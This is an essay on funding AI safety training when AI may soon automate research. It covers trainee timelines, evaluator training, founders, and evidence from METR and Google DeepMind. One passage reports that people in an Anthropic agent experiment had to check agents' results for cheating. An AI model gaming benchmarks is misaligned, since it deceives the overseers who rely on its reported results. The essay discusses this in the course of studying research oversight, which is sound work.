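One commenter on Bergal's post estimated that perhaps half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at AI research than the best models, because the models will improve faster than they do. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, and would already give less priority to the early stages of the pipeline, such as introductory courses.

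Another commenter objected that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from their research, and that they do more good by helping others understand what is happening with AI and by building tools that help companies and countries coordinate. The first commenter conceded that the argument applied much less to policy and communications, but thought that people who couldn't contribute to research would have trouble advancing, because mentors and collaborators would gain nothing from working with them.

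The same reply also argued that models help newcomers catch up, so nobody needs five years of research experience to be useful. The first commenter agreed about the five years but thought some minimum would still be needed. In their view, someone who knows too little about AI safety would end up managing a group of AI agents, and another agent could soon do that job.

Another respondent had seen many people, including some university students, become useful within a year of getting involved, and thought most capacity building still looked good even if very capable AI arrived soon. Someone else added that high-school students sometimes did so too. These are impressions of people who succeeded, so they may exaggerate how quickly a typical newcomer becomes useful.

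People who lag behind a model can still be useful. Someone who designs worse experiments than an agent may still notice that the agent measured the wrong thing. But agents cost so much less per hour than researchers that funding a newcomer who only adds more of the work agents already do is poor value for money. The objection is therefore strong against training large numbers of people to run standard experiments, but much weaker against training people to do what agents can't.

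### How long a trainee stays useful

Suppose a trainee needs 0.75 years to become useful, and AI takes over the role either two or five years after training begins. The trainee then has either 1.25 or 4.25 useful years. A tutor that cuts training to 0.4 years adds 0.35 useful years in both cases. That is 28% more useful time if AI takes over after two years and 8% more if it takes over after five, so faster teaching is worth proportionally more when time is short.

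The last column of the table instead covers the case where people who have learned to judge research stay useful until the tenth year, even after AI has taken over the rest of the work.

| | AI takes over after 2 years | AI takes over after 5 years | Judges stay useful for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months' training | 1.25 | 4.25 | 9.25 |
| Training with a tutor | 1.6 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Gain from the tutor | 28% | 8% | 4% |
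| Three-year doctorate | 0 | 2 | 7 |

Short timelines make a tutor more valuable but make training as a whole a worse investment. If training costs $50,000 either way, each useful year costs $40,000 without the tutor and $31,250 with it in the first case, compared with about $11,800 and $10,900 in the second. A funder who expects short timelines may want to fund fewer programmes, and should insist on fast teaching in those it keeps.

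Faster training helps only if people learn nearly as much. In the first case, the gain disappears if those who train with the tutor are less than 78% as productive as the others. In the second, where there is more time, the threshold rises to 92%, because even a small loss of skill outweighs the months saved. People could easily learn less with the tutor, as the programmers did who scored worse on a quiz after using a coding assistant.

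In the first case, a three-year doctorate produces nothing except what the student discovers during it. In the second, the graduate has two useful years and would have to be more than twice as productive as someone with nine months' training to make up for starting later.

If human judges stay useful, a doctoral graduate needs to be only 1.32 times as valuable as the person with short training, as the last column shows. Nine months may also be too short to make someone a good judge. Suppose only the doctorate does that, and it is uncertain whether human judges will still matter after AI takes over the research. If AI takes over after two years, the doctorate produces more useful years on average as long as the chance that judges still matter is above 18%. If AI takes over after five years, the chance has to be above 45%, because people who take the short course have more time to do useful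 research before the takeover.

So an early date for automation favours short courses only for people who will do work that AI is about to take over. But the calculation treats all years as equally valuable. If the most important decisions about AI come in the second year, someone still studying then will miss them, however good their judgement later becomes.

### Training people to judge research

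Experiments with agents are part of the case for training people to evaluate research instead of training more people to generate it. In Anthropic's August experiment, agents gained little from researchers' ideas, but people still had to choose the benchmarks, look for cheating and decide whether a better score meant a safer model. A programme that prepares fellows mainly to propose and run experiments is therefore training them for work that agents already do well.

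Si, Hashimoto and Yang found that experienced reviewers can't reliably pick the best ideas from written proposals. Funders might therefore do better to pay reviewers to judge finished work, where they can examine the data and ask for another experiment.

It is also unclear whether anyone can learn to judge research without doing it. People who debug their own experiments learn how results can be wrong, while a course that teaches only criticism might produce people who can list possible flaws but can't tell which ones matter. A programme could have fellows run a few experiments themselves, without handing them to a model, and spend the rest of their time judging agents' work. For example, they might read about a method, predict how well it will do on a benchmark its designer never saw, and then check the result. Because agents produce so many methods, a fellow could make more such predictions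 in a month than most researchers make in years.

This would train judgement only on crisp tasks. A question such as whether a body of evidence justifies trusting a model has no score to compare with a prediction. Fellows could try the hidden-error exercise Bowkis and colleagues suggest, but it would teach them only the kinds of error the organisers thought of.

For now, a shortage of evaluators seems more likely than a surplus, because agents produce a lot of work and people read little of it. But some people doubt that there will be many jobs directing teams of research agents, and think that beginners shouldn't get the ones there are. If a few hundred experienced people can oversee all of the agents' work, new evaluators will have little to do. Models may also become good judges, in which case evaluators would struggle to find useful work too, though later than everyone else.

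### Generalists, founders and grantmakers

A research field also needs people to run it. A commenter on Bergal's post described programmes turning their attention to policy researchers, operations staff, managers, recruiters, communicators and generalists. A follow-up post from April 2026 is titled *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists.* Bergal makes a similar point when listing vacancies. Constellation was looking for a chief executive, and Kairos, which runs a remote research-mentoring programme and supports university groups, wanted several early staff to take charge of whole areas of its work.

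*AI safety undervalues founders* traces the shortage to the field's origins. The movements that made AI safety popular came largely from academics and from individual contributors in technology companies, and they tend to admire brilliant solo technical work more than building organisations or coordinating people. The essay argues that growing public concern and new investment give the field a chance to direct money towards useful work, but only if it recruits founders fast enough.

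People may also avoid such jobs because they worry about what happens if their organisation fails. One commenter on Bergal's post suggested insurance, in which a funder would promise selected founders $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they failed and couldn't find another decent job. The maximum payout would be $300,000 per person. If 30% of founders failed and each drew $3,500 a month for four months, the average cost would be only $4,200 per founder. The suggestion depends on the commenter's belief that good people find work again quickly, but the insurance would give them less reason to hurry.

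Grantmakers may be among the scarcest generalists. If Coefficient Giving's 11 capacity-building staff spent all of 2025 on the $150 million they gave away, each was responsible for almost $14 million, or about $7,000 per working hour. Another commenter expected much more money soon from donors at Anthropic, and argued that the field would then lack good people and projects to spend it on. If so, capacity building should start early, because programmes take time to set up and their graduates can go on to start others.

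Agents weaken that argument if they can turn extra money directly into research, as Jan Leike hoped. But someone would still have to decide which questions the agents work on and whether to renew their budget. More money therefore makes judgement scarcer, whether it pays for people or computing power.

### Whether the pipeline also supplies AI companies

People who learn alignment also learn skills that help make AI more capable. A commenter worried that capacity building might therefore bring dangerous AI closer. Another replied with an example that used invented numbers. If 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 work on safety, a programme that sends 500 people to each side increases the capabilities group by 5% and the safety group by 50%, and the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1.

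The same commenter cited an analysis of MATS alumni in which 49% worked on alignment or control, 29% did independent alignment research and 1.4% worked on capabilities. Someone from MATS later gave a less favourable ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job, but thought a programme could send as many as 100 people into capabilities for each safety researcher before it did more harm than good. That break-even point matters more than the exact number of alumni on each side, but nobody in the discussion showed how to calculate it.

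Counting job titles also misses safety research that makes models more useful to their developers. One critic argued that methods for controlling today's models may mainly let companies build stronger ones, without helping to align AI much smarter than people. MATS might improve the ratio of researchers and still make the situation worse if most of its fellows did such work.

Capacity building may already have done its greatest harm. Another commenter said that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that capacity building has probably done more harm than good if those companies count among its results. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this plausible but not obvious. Anyone who counts the companies as a harm should also count the benefit of having people who worried about AI for years before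 it became powerful. Habryka thinks some capacity building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough test, he asks whether a programme sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI, or to places where their main job is to help others understand the situation accurately.

Habryka's test would count against a fellowship that mostly supplies staff to AI companies, even to their safety teams. A funder who thinks alignment research will happen mainly inside those companies would see the same fellowship as a success, and better data on alumni can't settle that disagreement.

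### The evidence on pace

How much time a trainee has to contribute depends on how quickly AI is taking over research, and the two most detailed reports from autumn 2026 differ on how quickly that is happening. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

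Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited the above-trend performance of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, notes that the model's documentation lists Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 31% chance that Google will report crossing at least one of them by the end of 2027.

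Both reports could be right. The companies may differ in how they use AI, and faster improvement on well-specified tasks may not show up in a broad index of capability. Google's position also seems to have shifted. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

METR's estimate deserves more weight because METR is outside Anthropic and has been willing to reject weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The conclusion rested partly on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions, and earlier METR work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the report didn't account for the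 possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. But outsiders can't fully check METR's November estimate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

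In July, Kwa (2026) argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, judging by Anthropic's code output, AI might already be more than doubling what its researchers achieved. By Amdahl's law, if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could at most double their code output. A larger increase would mean that the other work limits output less strictly than this. Others at METR, where Kwa then worked, disagreed with the model and its conclusion. In one reader's experience, faster coding let people test more product ideas but didn't help them find good ones more often.

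A doubled pace could matter a great deal to the trainee. If AI would have taken over the role in five years, it will now do so in 2.5. Nine months' training then leaves 1.75 useful years, a tutor adds 20% to that, and a three-year doctorate again produces nothing unless judges stay useful. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the fuzzy parts of alignment may not be approaching automation at the same rate.

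The two-year case in the trainee example is close to the forecast of the commenter who expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028. The five-year case is closer to the forecast from a simple model that Kwa published in February, which predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

All of this evidence concerns AI research in general. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data come mainly from capability benchmarks and may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. A funder would need to know this because faster capabilities research leaves trainees less time to do alignment research. Agents would do more of that research in their place if safety sped up equally, but not if only capabilities sped up.

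### What funders were buying in 2026

Coefficient Giving was still investing in people. Alongside its request for proposals for capacity building, Bergal listed six kinds of project that the team would like to see:

- written or video content about AI risk that reaches new audiences
- retreats where promising students meet professionals
- events that bring together people who disagree about AI
- introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics
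- larger conferences on AI risk for newcomers
- programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area for people in mid-career

Five of the six items on Bergal's list bring people together in some way, and the sixth, content, is mainly explanation. None is a technical course, an AI tutor or a programme to train evaluators. The focus on bringing people together fits the accounts of people whose careers changed because of someone they met. The list is also biased towards what worked before, as Bergal partly acknowledges by basing it on past successes as well as current needs.

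The same organisation funds technical research through a separate team, so it has options besides funding people or agents. In 2021, Bergal considered capacity building several times, perhaps ten times, more valuable than technical grantmaking, but thinks technical opportunities have improved significantly since.

Uncertainty about pace gives funders a reason to prefer commitments they can change. A nine-month fellowship can teach different skills to next year's fellows if agents take over this year's work. A three-year doctoral grant is harder to adapt, but a funder could let the student change topic or move into reviewing agents' research after the first year. The grant could then still train a good judge of research without relying on one forecast for all three years.
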